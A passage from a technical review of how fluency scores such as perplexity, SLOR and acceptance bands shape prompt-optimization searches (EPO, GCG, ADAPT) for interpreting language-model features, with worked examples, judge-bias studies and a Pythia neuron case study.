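Here p(s) is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence, and p_u(s) is the product of its tokens' overall frequencies. SLOR therefore measures how much the context helps the model predict the tokens. A higher score should mean a more acceptable sentence.

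The following invented examples show what the correction does. The frequency cost is the average negative logarithm of the tokens' overall frequencies.

| Text | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Frequency cost | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sentence, common words | 3.5 | about 33 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Good sentence, rare words | 5.0 | about 148 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Common words in random order | 6.8 | about 898 | 6.5 | −0.3 |
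| Rare tokens in random order | 11.0 | about 59,900 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| The same rare tokens, followed by one copy | 5.65 | about 284 | 11.0 | 5.35 |

SLOR scores the two good sentences equally, whereas perplexity favours the one with common words. This would help with a prompt such as the one about Dadaab, where the rare name has little bearing on the grammar. But the last row has the highest SLOR, because copying makes rare tokens easy to predict and SLOR rises with the gap between their probability in context and their overall frequency. A search that used SLOR instead of cross-entropy could therefore favour repeated gibberish more strongly.

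*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) applied SLOR to machine-shortened sentences. SLOR agreed with human fluency ratings significantly better than measures that count the words shared with a human-written version. Even so, Graham and colleagues cite this paper among their evidence that most fluency measures without a human-written reference correlate weakly with human judgement. Their own correlation of 0.94 is unusually high, and a likely reason is the wide range of quality in their sample.

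More recent work questions whether one correction suits every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, estimated the size of the corrections from human ratings. Their score, MORCELA, is

$$\mathrm{MORCELA}(s) = \frac{\log p(s) - \beta \log p_u(s) + \gamma}{n}$$

The number β sets the strength of the frequency correction, and γ adjusts the correction for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is the same as SLOR. MORCELA matched human judgements better than SLOR did for Pythia and OPT models. SLOR overcorrected for length and frequency. Larger models needed less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words from context, but every model needed some.

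A frequency correction, like a baseline, therefore has to be fitted to the judge. The γ term matters most for short texts, since dividing by n spreads it over fewer tokens. Values of β and γ fitted to ordinary sentences may not suit optimized prompts. In the invented examples, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the repeated gibberish still scores best, at −0.15, compared with −0.25 for the good sentence with common words.

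Hu and colleagues pointed out that a grammatical sentence is less probable when its message is unusual. Neither correction fully solves this problem, because an odd combination of common words is still improbable.

### Recognizing the feature

Someone who studies a feature needs to see what activates it, and a fluent prompt may not show this. Cardoso and colleagues therefore asked their raters about the pattern. Their scale ran as follows:

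1. The prompt shows no discernible pattern.
2. It is in the right general area of meaning but is otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern is understandable with the help of the context, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clearly present but differs from the examples, for instance in its language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 SAE latents. Fifty came from the last three layers sampled and included many difficult cases. Cardoso and colleagues added ten latents for which an optimized prompt had produced a higher activation than the best natural example, to find out whether very high activations came with recognizable patterns. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the authors, the max-activating examples, and three prompts in random order, one each from plain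 GCG, GCG with a self-perplexity penalty at λ = 1, and ADAPT. Each prompt was shown with its three most likely next tokens, because some latents respond to what the model is about to predict.

The raters agreed moderately well. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.650, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff's guideline treats as enough for tentative conclusions. The closer comparison from *ContextBench* is the single-annotator figure of 0.79, because the 0.95 describes an average of five people and would be misleading here. Some difference is to be expected, since deciding whether a prompt shows a latent's pattern takes more interpretation than deciding whether a sentence sounds natural.

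Ratings for GCG with and without the fluency penalty had very similar distributions and did not differ significantly, although the penalty seemed to bring the ratings slightly closer together. For plain GCG, higher activation correlated with better ratings (0.645). The great majority of prompts that activated the latent more strongly than any natural example were interpretable, but the relationship was less clear at lower activations. The ten extra latents may have raised the correlation, because adding cases from the top of a range tends to do so.

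Fluency may still help interpretation, despite the absence of a significant gain. Cardoso and colleagues rated prompts at only one value of λ, which may have been too low to matter for some latents. Late layers tend to have larger activations, and if a latent reaches 100, λ = 1 trades only 1 per cent of the activation for a cross-entropy reduction of one nat per token. The penalty may also have made the text easier to read while lowering the activation. Lower activation went with worse ratings, so the two effects could have cancelled out.

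The raters also knew the explanation, so they were checking whether a known pattern was present. A researcher investigating an unfamiliar feature often has no explanation and must work out the pattern, and readable text might help more with that. But having the explanation let the raters rate latents whose pattern is hard to infer even from natural examples.

These results are compatible with those of Graham and colleagues because a prompt can do well on one scale and badly on the other. In a separate experiment, ADAPT searched for a prompt to activate both a latent for the Marvel films and a latent for magnets. The result contained the words "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", preceded by fragments such as "aanki". It is a poor sentence, but anyone who knows that Tony Stark is a Marvel character can recognize both patterns. The story sentence about weather and unsuitable gear is fluent,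 but it would get the lowest rating as an illustration of either latent.

A fluency penalty can thus lower cross-entropy, and may make the text more fluent to human readers, without making the feature easier to recognize. Neither study measured all three outcomes on the same prompts. *ContextBench* has no human ratings of how well a prompt reveals a feature, and Cardoso and colleagues did not ask people to rate fluency.

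### Choosing between excerpts

Comparing two texts is often easier than scoring each one. Franca and Tong showed nine people pairs of 35-word excerpts from different, unnamed sources and asked them to choose one or skip the pair if they could not decide. The 13 sources were real web text and twelve trained text generators, eleven of them diffusion models. Removing four flagged answers left 300 comparisons, which cover all 78 possible pairs of sources and include each generator 41 to 49 times.

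Franca and Tong turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If source i has rating Rᵢ and source j has rating Rⱼ, the expected score of i is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the winner's rating rises by 32 times the difference between 1 and its expected score, and the loser's falls by the same amount. A win between equally rated sources therefore moves each rating by 16 points. Neighbouring generators often differ by less than that, so the ratings are better for grouping generators into broad tiers than for ranking them exactly.

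Raters also miss many faults when they see only short excerpts. The human raters placed two of the generators above real text, and the higher of the two would be expected to win about 60 per cent of comparisons with real text. Nemotron, a large language model that was given the full texts, rated real text far above every generator. By its ratings, real text would be expected to win about 95 per cent of comparisons with even the best generator. A generator can apparently produce 35 good words and still lose coherence later. For 12-token prompts, the human result on short excerpts may be more relevant.

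Four language models rated the same generators. They compared each pair of texts in both orders and could answer that one was better, that both were good or that both were bad, with the last two answers counted as ties. The table gives the rank correlation of each model's ratings, and of perplexity, with the human ratings across the twelve generators. Franca and Tong report the figure for Nemotron, and the others are calculated from their published ratings and perplexities.

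| Judge | Share of ties | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 22% | 0.67 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 large | | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 58% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 58% | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 93% | −0.10 |

The figure of 0.67 compares Nemotron's ranking of twelve generators with the human ranking, and is not the share of pairs on which they agreed. With only twelve generators the uncertainty is large, and a rough 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.9. MiniMax-M3 did badly mainly because it labelled both texts bad in nearly every comparison, which left its ratings almost equal.

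Nemotron's advantage over perplexity is negligible here. Both rankings differed from the human one mainly on one generator, CoBit-M, which ranked first by perplexity, third by Nemotron and ninth by the human raters. Without CoBit-M, the correlation with human ratings rises to 0.89 for perplexity and 0.77 for Nemotron. On ordinary output from trained models, perplexity computed with an old and fairly small model matched human ratings at least as well as a modern model's answers to questions about quality.

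Perplexity and Nemotron's ratings differ greatly on text that exploits the perplexity measure. Nemotron rated the four nonsense samplers below every trained generator, yet some of them had excellent perplexity. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.90 across the twelve trained generators, but fell to 0.46 when the samplers were included. The human study left out the samplers because Franca and Tong considered their incoherence obvious, so it cannot measure how far perplexity departs from human opinion on such text. Because a prompt search with a strong fluency penalty favours such text, agreement measured on ordinary text may overstate agreement on the search's results.

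### How a model's rating differs from its perplexity

A language model that computes perplexity can also rate the quality of a text. A program puts the whole text into a prompt with a question about its quality and takes the rating from the model's answer.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculated such ratings from the probabilities of the answers. The model reads a user's question and two responses, labelled A and B, explains its reasoning and names the better one. At the point where the model gives its verdict, the program reads the probabilities of the two letters and computes

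$$\mathrm{score}_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, response A scores 0.75. Models often favour a particular position, so the program swaps the responses and repeats the question. If the same response scores 0.45 when labelled B, its final score is the average, 0.60.

A model may assign high probability to every token of a repeated paragraph and still rate the text as bad, because its rating depends on what it has learned about good and bad writing. Franca and Tong describe perplexity as a double proxy, in which a model stands in for a person and probability stands in for quality. Asking the model for a rating removes the second proxy, but a model is still standing in for a person.

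A researcher could also ask a model to rate how recognizable a feature is, which perplexity cannot measure, using the scale that Cardoso and colleagues gave their raters. But the result depends on the wording of the question and the permitted answers. For example, MiniMax-M3 might have been more useful if Franca and Tong had not allowed it to reject both texts.

Like perplexity, ratings of single texts don't measure diversity, whether people or models give them. A rater who sees one prompt at a time can't tell that a search has returned five versions of the same idea. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting measures of diversity alongside any rating.

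### Do models favour text they can predict?

If a model gives better ratings to text that it finds predictable, its ratings share some of perplexity's bias. Wataoka and colleagues tested this with the Chatbot Arena dataset, which contains 33,000 dialogues, each with two responses and a human verdict on the pair. They first measured how much models prefer their own writing. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5 per cent of cases when they preferred its response, but in only 42.5 per cent when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which slightly undervalued their own responses.

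To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity and calculated how often each response won. Most of the six open models in the main test clearly preferred the response with lower perplexity, and four preferred it more strongly than people did. Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families later showed the same pattern. For most models, it made little difference whether the model had written the response itself. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that models favour their own text largely because it has low perplexity for them. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

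Later studies have found that predictability explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares outputs that are similarly predictable to the judge model. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The judges' own outputs rarely had high perplexity, so the comparison is unreliable for less predictable texts.

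*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines judges that compare answers in different languages. The difference in log-perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so it accounted for about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

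A strong model may also rate its own responses highly because they are good, which can look like bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's ratings of its own responses with separate "gold" judgements of their quality and counts only the excess as bias. Wataoka and colleagues use human verdicts for a similar purpose. Predictable text may also be better on average, so preferring it is a bias only when the preference is stronger than the text's quality justifies.

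The evidence suggests that a model's rating of an optimized prompt is only partly independent of the perplexity it assigns. Nemotron rejected the nonsense samplers, which shows that a preference for predictable text does not always outweigh an obvious lack of sense. The preference could matter more between prompts of similar quality, such as one with a rare but accurate term and one with a common phrase. If the same model computes the fluency penalty and rates the finished prompts, it may favour the common phrase twice.

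## How can a search be kept from exploiting its fluency score?

People and strong language models reject most nonsense when they read it, but a search scores tens of thousands of candidates, so it needs a way to decide which to keep that takes little compute. If some kind of bad text gets a good score, the search will tend to find it. Three invented prompts show what the usual remedies do.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Perplexity |
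|---|---|---|---|
| A: word fragments and symbols | 10 | 7.0 | about 1,097 |
| B: a readable phrase | 7 | 3.5 | about 33 |
| C: one word repeated | 9 | 1.2 | about 3.3 |

Someone who wants to understand the feature would probably prefer B, unless the feature really does respond to repetition.

### The linear penalty

EPO subtracts λ times the cross-entropy from the activation. At λ = 1, the scores are 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 7.8 for C. B doesn't score highest at any weight, because A does when λ is below about 0.17 and C does at every weight above that.

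C has both a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy than B, so any score, linear or not, that rises with activation and never rises with cross-entropy ranks C above B. For the same reason, B isn't on the Pareto frontier, and a researcher who looks only at the frontier will never see it.

The weight also depends on the feature's scale. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for features whose values are about as large as the cross-entropy, and they warn that other features need different settings or rescaling. If the three activations were 100, 70 and 90, λ = 1 would select A. Dividing each activation by the activation of the strongest natural example would make weights more comparable between features. Cardoso and colleagues report their results as this ratio, but their search objective uses the raw activation.

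### A threshold and a growing weight

ADAPT changes the linear penalty in two ways. In round i, a prompt t has the score

$$S_i(t) = f(t) - \lambda_i\,\max(0,\;H(t)-\tau)$$

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(i-i_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Cross-entropy below the threshold τ adds no penalty. The weight λᵢ grows towards λ_max along an S-shaped curve with steepness s, rising fastest in round i_mid. Setting τ to 0 restores the penalty on the whole cross-entropy, and setting s to 0 keeps the weight constant at half of λ_max.

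The weight starts low because constant penalties lowered the activations in earlier tests. The next table applies the formulas to the three prompts over 25 rounds, the length of an ADAPT run. The maximum weight is 3, as in ADAPT, and the other settings (τ = 4, s = 0.5 and i_mid = 12) are invented.

| Round | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | **9.8** | 7 | 9 |
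| 8 | 0.36 | 8.9 | 7 | **9** |
| 12 | 1.50 | 5.5 | 7 | **9** |
| 25 | 3.00 | 1.0 | 7 | **9** |

A leads in the early rounds, so the search can build on a strong but unreadable prompt. By the end, A is far behind and C, not B, leads.

The threshold removes part of C's advantage. Neither B nor C is penalized now, so C wins only because its activation is higher. If C's activation were 6, C would still beat B under the linear penalty at λ = 1, by 4.8 to 3.5, but B would win under the threshold, by 7 to 6. A threshold therefore works against repetition that improves only the fluency score, but not against repetition that also activates the feature.

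The threshold should be near the cross-entropy of ordinary text of the same length. For 12-token prompts under Pythia-12B, a threshold of 4 would be slightly above the ordinary-text average of 3.7. ADAPT's published settings include the maximum weight but not the threshold.

A growing fluency weight also makes old scores obsolete. ADAPT divides its prompts into groups and reserves places for each group's best prompts from all rounds so far. Prompt A scores 9.8 in round 4 but would score only 1.0 in round 25. Unless the program recalculates scores with the current weight, A could keep its place because of a score from when the weight was small.

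When the run ends, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest raw activation. The penalty affects which prompts survive, but not which survivor ADAPT returns. If A, B and C all survived, ADAPT would return A.

### An acceptance band

*ContextBench* applies a different rule after the search. From each method's outputs, Graham and colleagues keep those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, then select the one with the strongest effect. They added the lower limit because very low values often indicate one word repeated, and the upper limit because text with very high values is clearly not fluent. In the example, A and B fall within this range, but C does not. Fluency doesn't affect the choice between A and B, so A is selected for its stronger effect.

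The upper limit of 9 nats is very generous. It equals a perplexity of about 8,100 and lies 4.8 standard deviations above the average cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile under Pythia-12B. That baseline doesn't transfer exactly to the Gemma and Llama models in *ContextBench*, but the prompts for SAE latents there are 36 tokens long. Longer text usually has a lower cross-entropy, so length makes the limit look even looser. Graham and colleagues chose the band to match the range they observed in human text. The strangest passages in the sample set the top of such a range, so it is a poor limit for ordinary writing. With an upper limit of 5.9 nats, two standard deviations above the Pile average, the band would reject A and select B.

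The lower limit has the opposite fault of excluding ordinary text. If the cross-entropies of the Pile slices were normally distributed, about a quarter would be below 3. In the tests on 102 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, 21 per cent of the max-activating examples, which are real text, fell outside the band. So did 57 per cent of the prompts that GPT-4o wrote from a description of the latent and some examples, probably mostly because they were too predictable. For 27 of the latents, none of GPT-4o's six prompts was eligible.

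Some repetitive text also falls within the band, because the lower limit excludes only text that is predictable almost throughout. The earlier example of six gibberish tokens and one copy of them has a cross-entropy of about 4.8, near the middle.

### Measuring repetition separately

Giving the judge a better context removes some faults, such as the odd first tokens that disappeared once researchers put a chat prefix before the prompt. It doesn't remove repetition, because language models predict text partly by copying. A second measure can test for repetition instead. If such a test rejects C, the linear penalty at λ = 1 selects B, by 3.5 to 3, but A would win at any λ below about 0.86.

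The simplest measure is token entropy, which shows how evenly a text spreads its tokens:

$$H_{\text{tok}} = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here p_v is the share of the text's tokens that are v. A prompt of one token repeated twelve times has an entropy of 0, and a prompt of twelve different tokens has an entropy of ln 12, or 2.48 nats. Another measure is the share of repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens.

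*RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures alongside perplexity under GPT-2 large. The researchers had diffusion language models trained on texts of 1,024 tokens write texts of up to 8,192 tokens. They compared the unmodified models with several adaptations, including NTK scaling, which changes how the model represents positions in a long text. Each row of the table is an average over 1,000 texts.

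| Model and length of text | Perplexity | Token entropy | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELF-B, 1,024 tokens | 24.42 | 5.15 | 4.4% |
| ELF-B, 8,192 tokens | 1.36 | 0.94 | 42.6% |
| ELF-B with NTK scaling, 8,192 tokens | 1.72 | 0.55 | 15.3% |
| ELF-M, 4,096 tokens | 218.21 | 5.34 | 0.1% |
| ELF-M, 8,192 tokens | 3.84 | 0.80 | 95.1% |

When ELF-B writes texts eight times as long, its perplexity is far lower, but the entropy shows that the long texts use very few different tokens. Guo and colleagues flag any average entropy below 5 so that readers don't miss this when perplexity is low.

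The two measures don't always agree. With NTK scaling, the entropy is the lowest in the table, but only 15.3 per cent of the four-word sequences are repeats, perhaps because a long run without spaces counts as a single word. The 4,096-token texts from ELF-M look normal on both measures, although their perplexity of 218 is very high for that length. Measures of repetition can't detect text that is incoherent for other reasons.

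The minimum entropy of 5 nats doesn't work for short prompts. A text needs at least 149 different tokens to reach it, so every 12-token prompt would fail. Researchers would have to set a new minimum from ordinary text of the same length, as they do for perplexity.

Token entropy also ignores order, so a cycle of 400 common tokens passes an entropy check. N-grams do reflect order. In the 12-token prompt made of a six-token block and its copy, three of the nine four-token sequences are repeats. But a pattern with one changing element can avoid exact repeats. If each word, number and colon is one token, "Item 1: Item 2: Item 3: Item 4:" has twelve tokens and no repeated four-token sequence, though two of its eleven adjacent pairs are repeats.

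### Compression as a test for copying

A compression program can find both kinds of pattern. Programs of the Lempel-Ziv type read a text from left to right and look for the longest match with what came before. They replace a match with two numbers, its length and its distance back. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, use a version in which a match of L tokens at a distance of D tokens costs

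$$\log_2 L + \log_2 D + 1 \text{ bits}$$

A token without a match costs log₂|V| + 1 bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, that is 16.6 bits. Applied to three 12-token prompts, the formula gives these compressed lengths:

| Prompt | Compressed length |
|---|---|
| Twelve different tokens | 199 bits |
| Six different tokens and one copy of them | 106 bits |
| "Item 1: Item 2: Item 3: Item 4:" | 112 bits |

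The numbered pattern, which had no repeated four-token sequences, compresses nearly as well as the copied block.

Every compressor corresponds to a language model whose cross-entropy is the compressed length per token, and every language model can serve as a compressor. The model for a Lempel-Ziv compressor has no prior information about English and predicts only from the text so far. If a prompt compresses well and also has low perplexity under the judge, the low perplexity probably comes from copying, but if it compresses poorly, the low perplexity may come from good grammar or familiar wording.

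Ginart and colleagues use this relationship to stop reasoning models from falling into loops. Before the model chooses a token, their program calculates how much each possible token would add to the compressed length, multiplies that amount by a strength setting, and adds the result to the token's logit. Tokens that continue a repetition add little length, so they become less likely. With this penalty, open-source reasoning models could always take the most probable token without getting stuck in a loop.

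Two standard penalties based on single tokens failed in up to 4 per cent of cases or more. One lowers the logit of every token already used, regardless of how often it occurred. At high settings it also suppresses spaces and full stops, which every text needs. The other grows each time a token is used, so the model repeats one token until the penalty becomes too high, then starts repeating another. A prompt search might get round a penalty on single-token counts in the same way.

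Compression is less reliable on short texts. Ginart and colleagues say it works well on natural language of at least a few hundred tokens. In a 12-token prompt, a second "the" five tokens after the first takes only 3.3 bits to encode instead of 16.6, so a normal sentence can look repetitive. Compressors of this type can ignore matches below a minimum length. With a minimum of two tokens, the second "the" would no longer count as a match, but the numbered pattern would take 140 bits instead of 112 and become harder to detect.

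### Word frequency, stock wording and sets of prompts

SLOR, which corrects a text's score for how common its words are, addresses a different fault by giving a poor score to common words in random order. It doesn't help against prompt C because it favours repeated text. It isn't always useful for ordinary sentences either. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with its models, and adds other corrections for word frequency.

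| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | A few tokens used many times | Long cycles |
| Repeated four-token sequences | Copied blocks | Patterns with a changing element |
| Compressed length | Copied blocks and many fixed patterns | Words in random order |
| SLOR | Common words in random order | Repetition |

A familiar licence notice passes all four tests. It need not be repetitive, and its words fit their context very well. Counting the prompt's exact matches in a large text collection would catch some of this wording, but would miss a notice with a few words changed.

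Like ratings of single texts, these measures can't detect when a set of prompts lacks variety. Franca and Tong detect this with Self-BLEU, which measures how many short phrases the texts in a set share. Self-BLEU is 0.05 for real web text and 1 for their Periodic sampler, whose output never changes. Their Mirror sampler has a Self-BLEU of 0.053 and a token entropy of 5.20, so it passes both checks even though half of each text is a copy of the other half. A test for copied blocks within each text would catch it.

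A program can run most of these tests without a language model, so they add little compute to a search. They can reject finished candidates, but they can't help shortlist replacement tokens because they don't provide a useful gradient. Some latents respond to repetition or numbered lists, and filtering with these tests would remove their best prompts. It is safer to report the measure beside each prompt and compare it with the latent's max-activating examples.

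A narrower filter bans particular words, as Thompson and colleagues did in the "dog" experiment. *ContextBench* shows why this can be necessary. In eight of the 20 stories inspected, EPO had simply inserted the target word into the sentence, and GCG did so equally often. Graham and colleagues recommend discarding such candidates during the search.

### Rewrites by GPT-4o

A search can start with better candidates instead of penalizing bad text. EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, the two extensions of EPO in *ContextBench*, replace many tokens at once, so they can reach fluent prompts that single-token replacements often miss.

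For SAE latents, an EPO-Assist run lasts 150 rounds. Every 50 rounds, GPT-4o sees the current prompts ranked by activation but gets no description of the latent. It is told to write natural, grammatical texts of similar length, including some plain paraphrases of the strongest prompts and at least one text that stays close to the best prompt. It is also told to try different guesses about what activates the latent. EPO then continues to edit these texts token by token.

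In the story task, GPT-4o isn't given the target word, so it has to infer from EPO's candidates which words matter. It writes some near-paraphrases with better grammar, some sentences that keep only the apparent trigger words, and some free rewrites.

When GPT-4o-mini was the assistant in this task, the prompts had a much lower and less variable cross-entropy, but they changed the model's predictions slightly less.

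| Assistant | Mean cross-entropy | Standard deviation | Mean improvement in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.46 | 2.23 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.38 | 1.22 | 1.71 |

The gap of 3.08 nats is nearly three times the standard deviation of the Pile slices. GPT-4o was instructed to stay close to EPO's candidates, which are often strange, so the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4o writes worse English.

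Inside the acceptance band, the order reversed, and the version with GPT-4o-mini had the stronger effect on predictions 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's average score was just below the upper limit, so many of its strongest prompts were probably ineligible. Lowering the limit to 5.9 would exclude GPT-4o's average prompt but, if the values are roughly normal, keep about two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's prompts. The choice of limits can therefore determine which assistant looks better.

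### Refilling the gaps with LLaDA

Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25 per cent, to give the gap-filling model LLaDA some fixed points for the sentence's structure. LLaDA then replaces the tokens that aren't frozen. In a 36-token prompt, nine tokens are frozen for their activation and about seven at random, so LLaDA replaces about 20.

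A token's own activation is an imperfect guide to its importance. Suppose a latent activates on "magnet" only when "Stark" comes earlier in the prompt, but doesn't activate on "Stark" itself. The program will always keep "magnet" but may let LLaDA replace "Stark", which would remove the activation. Selection should reject the new prompt, so usually only a proposal is wasted. A meaningless fragment with a high activation is harder to fix, because the program keeps it and LLaDA can only write better text around it.

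Both methods bring a second model's learned distribution of text into the search. The model under study still computes the fluency penalty, but GPT-4o or LLaDA supplies much of the wording. A paper that reports only the self-perplexity of these prompts omits the second model's influence, and the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini shows how much the choice of that model can matter.

Giving the search better candidates doesn't correct a faulty score. If GPT-4o rewrote prompt A as prompt B, prompt C would still score higher, and EPO would keep it. Fluent rewrites may still reduce some shortcuts, such as inserting the target word. EPO-Assist did this in two of the 20 inspected stories, compared with eight for EPO, though 20 stories are too few to establish the difference.

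### The same objective with different proposals

The experiments of Nando Tezoh and colleagues help to separate the effect of the proposals from that of the penalty. Their sampler and their version of GCG with a penalty use the same objective:

$$\log P(a \mid q) + \log P(q)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the answer a given the question q, and the second is the log-probability of the question. For a question of ten tokens, the second term is minus ten times its cross-entropy, so the objective matches EPO's formula with λ = 10, the highest weight Thompson and colleagues used. GCG still produced mostly gibberish when it started from random tokens. A language model gave most of GCG's questions a middling score for grammar, often between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1, while the sampler's questions mostly received scores between 0.9 and 1.

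The sampler's proposals may not explain the whole difference, because the sampler also started from a readable question. It proposes replacing a token in 60 per cent of its steps, inserting one in 20 per cent and deleting one in 20 per cent. Once it settles down, it accepts only about 2 per cent of these changes, so much of the original wording may survive.

Fluent proposals don't guarantee a fluent result. For an answer about the two sides in the First World War, the sampler returned "was the and fought in ww1 together too?" The words are ordinary, but the names of the countries are missing, perhaps because the sampler deleted them.

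## How does the choice of judge change what the search finds?

A judge affects a search while it runs and again afterwards, when a researcher decides which prompts are fluent enough to count. The later effect is easier to examine because anyone with the published scores can change the cutoff and see which prompts remain. L10.N5, the "example" neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, is a good test case. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times and published 14 of the resulting prompts.

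### One neuron under two limits

The table shows ten of those prompts. The two limits are 5.9 nats, which is two standard deviations above the average for ordinary text of this length, and 9 nats, which Graham and colleagues use in their benchmark.

| End of the prompt or whole prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 | both limits |
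| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 | both limits |
| "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 | both limits |
| "Jenni Maree, use the percent (so if" | 4.95 | 6.52 | both limits |
| "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 | 9 only |
| "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 | 9 only |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 | 9 only |
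| "Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 | 9 only |
| "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 | 9 only |
| "… reported alterations (\* ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 | neither |

Seven of the 14 prompts have a cross-entropy below 5.9. Of these, the prompt that activates the neuron most strongly, at 7.34, ends in the ordinary phrase "so for example", and others end in "eg", "i.e" or "so if". A reader would conclude that the neuron responds to wording that introduces an example, which matches its behaviour at activations above 5.

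Raising the limit to 9 adds six prompts and lifts the highest activation to 10.16. Some of the new prompts combine several phrases, such as "for EX'd example" and "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when a prompt contains more than one. One combination, "(ie example, if", also passes the stricter limit, but it activates the neuron less than the plain phrase does. The fluent prompts alone would therefore give a reader little reason to suspect that combining phrases helps.

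The odd triggers are not always much stronger. "Example f.ie." activates the neuron only 0.09 units more than "so for example", although its prompt has a cross-entropy 4.5 nats higher. The odd trigger is more useful as a clue to the mechanism, because it suggests that "example" and "i.e." may activate the neuron through separate parts of the model.

Two prompts in the table end in "so for example", but their activations are 7.34 and 10.13, so the difference must come from the earlier text. A reader would see this effect of context only under the looser limit, not the stricter one, and could hardly explain it even then, because the earlier text is "Longlowball in percent apart used number" and an opening bracket. The bracket may matter, since one comes shortly before the phrase in seven of the 14 prompts, and writers often put "i.e." and "e.g." in brackets. Adding a bracket to the fluent prompt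 and measuring the activation again would test this.

Misspelled prompts fall on both sides of the stricter limit. The prompt with "Exsample" passes, while the one with "For exampl," fails, even though it activates the neuron much more strongly. The spelling probably explains little of the difference in their cross-entropy. A misspelling that adds 6 nats to a 12-token prompt raises the average by only 0.5 nats, and these two prompts are almost 3 nats apart. The text before the misspelling probably matters more. "Company-phone-number,email-address" follows a familiar pattern, but "Select Correspond with Source" does not. A limit on average cross-entropy therefore tests mostly the text around the trigger. To find out whether the neuron tolerates misspellings, a researcher could put "exampl," into an ordinary sentence.

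Even the looser limit excludes the prompt that ends with "Ejemplo" (Spanish for "example"), the only one of the 14 prompts to show that the neuron also responds to another language.

Chance can matter as much as the limit. The highest activation in each of the 60 runs ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A researcher who ran EPO once and kept only fluent prompts might have learned nothing about this neuron.

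For some targets, prompts can be as fluent as ordinary text and lose only part of the response. In the experiment with random directions in the model's activations, Thompson and colleagues looked at prompts whose responses were up to three standard deviations below the strongest, using the standard deviation of responses to random prompts. The most fluent of these prompts had cross-entropies distributed much like those of text from the Pile.

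### Opposite winners in two comparisons

Fluency rules can also affect which search method looks better. Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of SAE latents. Cardoso and colleagues compared prompts by activation alone, and found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent. Both teams studied latents from Gemma 2 2B, but their experiments differed in several other ways.

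| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 102, from layer 15 upwards | 486, from six layers between 3 and 25 |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| Rounds | 150 | 50 |
| GCG | One prompt at a time, three starts | Six independent prompts |
| EPO | Population of eight, three starts | Population of six |
| Prompts that count | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All |
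| Winner | EPO, on 92.4% | GCG, on 63.2% |

The band hurt GCG, since only 124 of its 306 prompts fell inside, compared with 754 of EPO's 838. For 22 latents, GCG had no eligible prompt. The comparison seems to leave those latents out, because EPO's 92.4 per cent win rate corresponds to 73 wins on 79 latents. Counting them as wins for EPO would have widened the gap.

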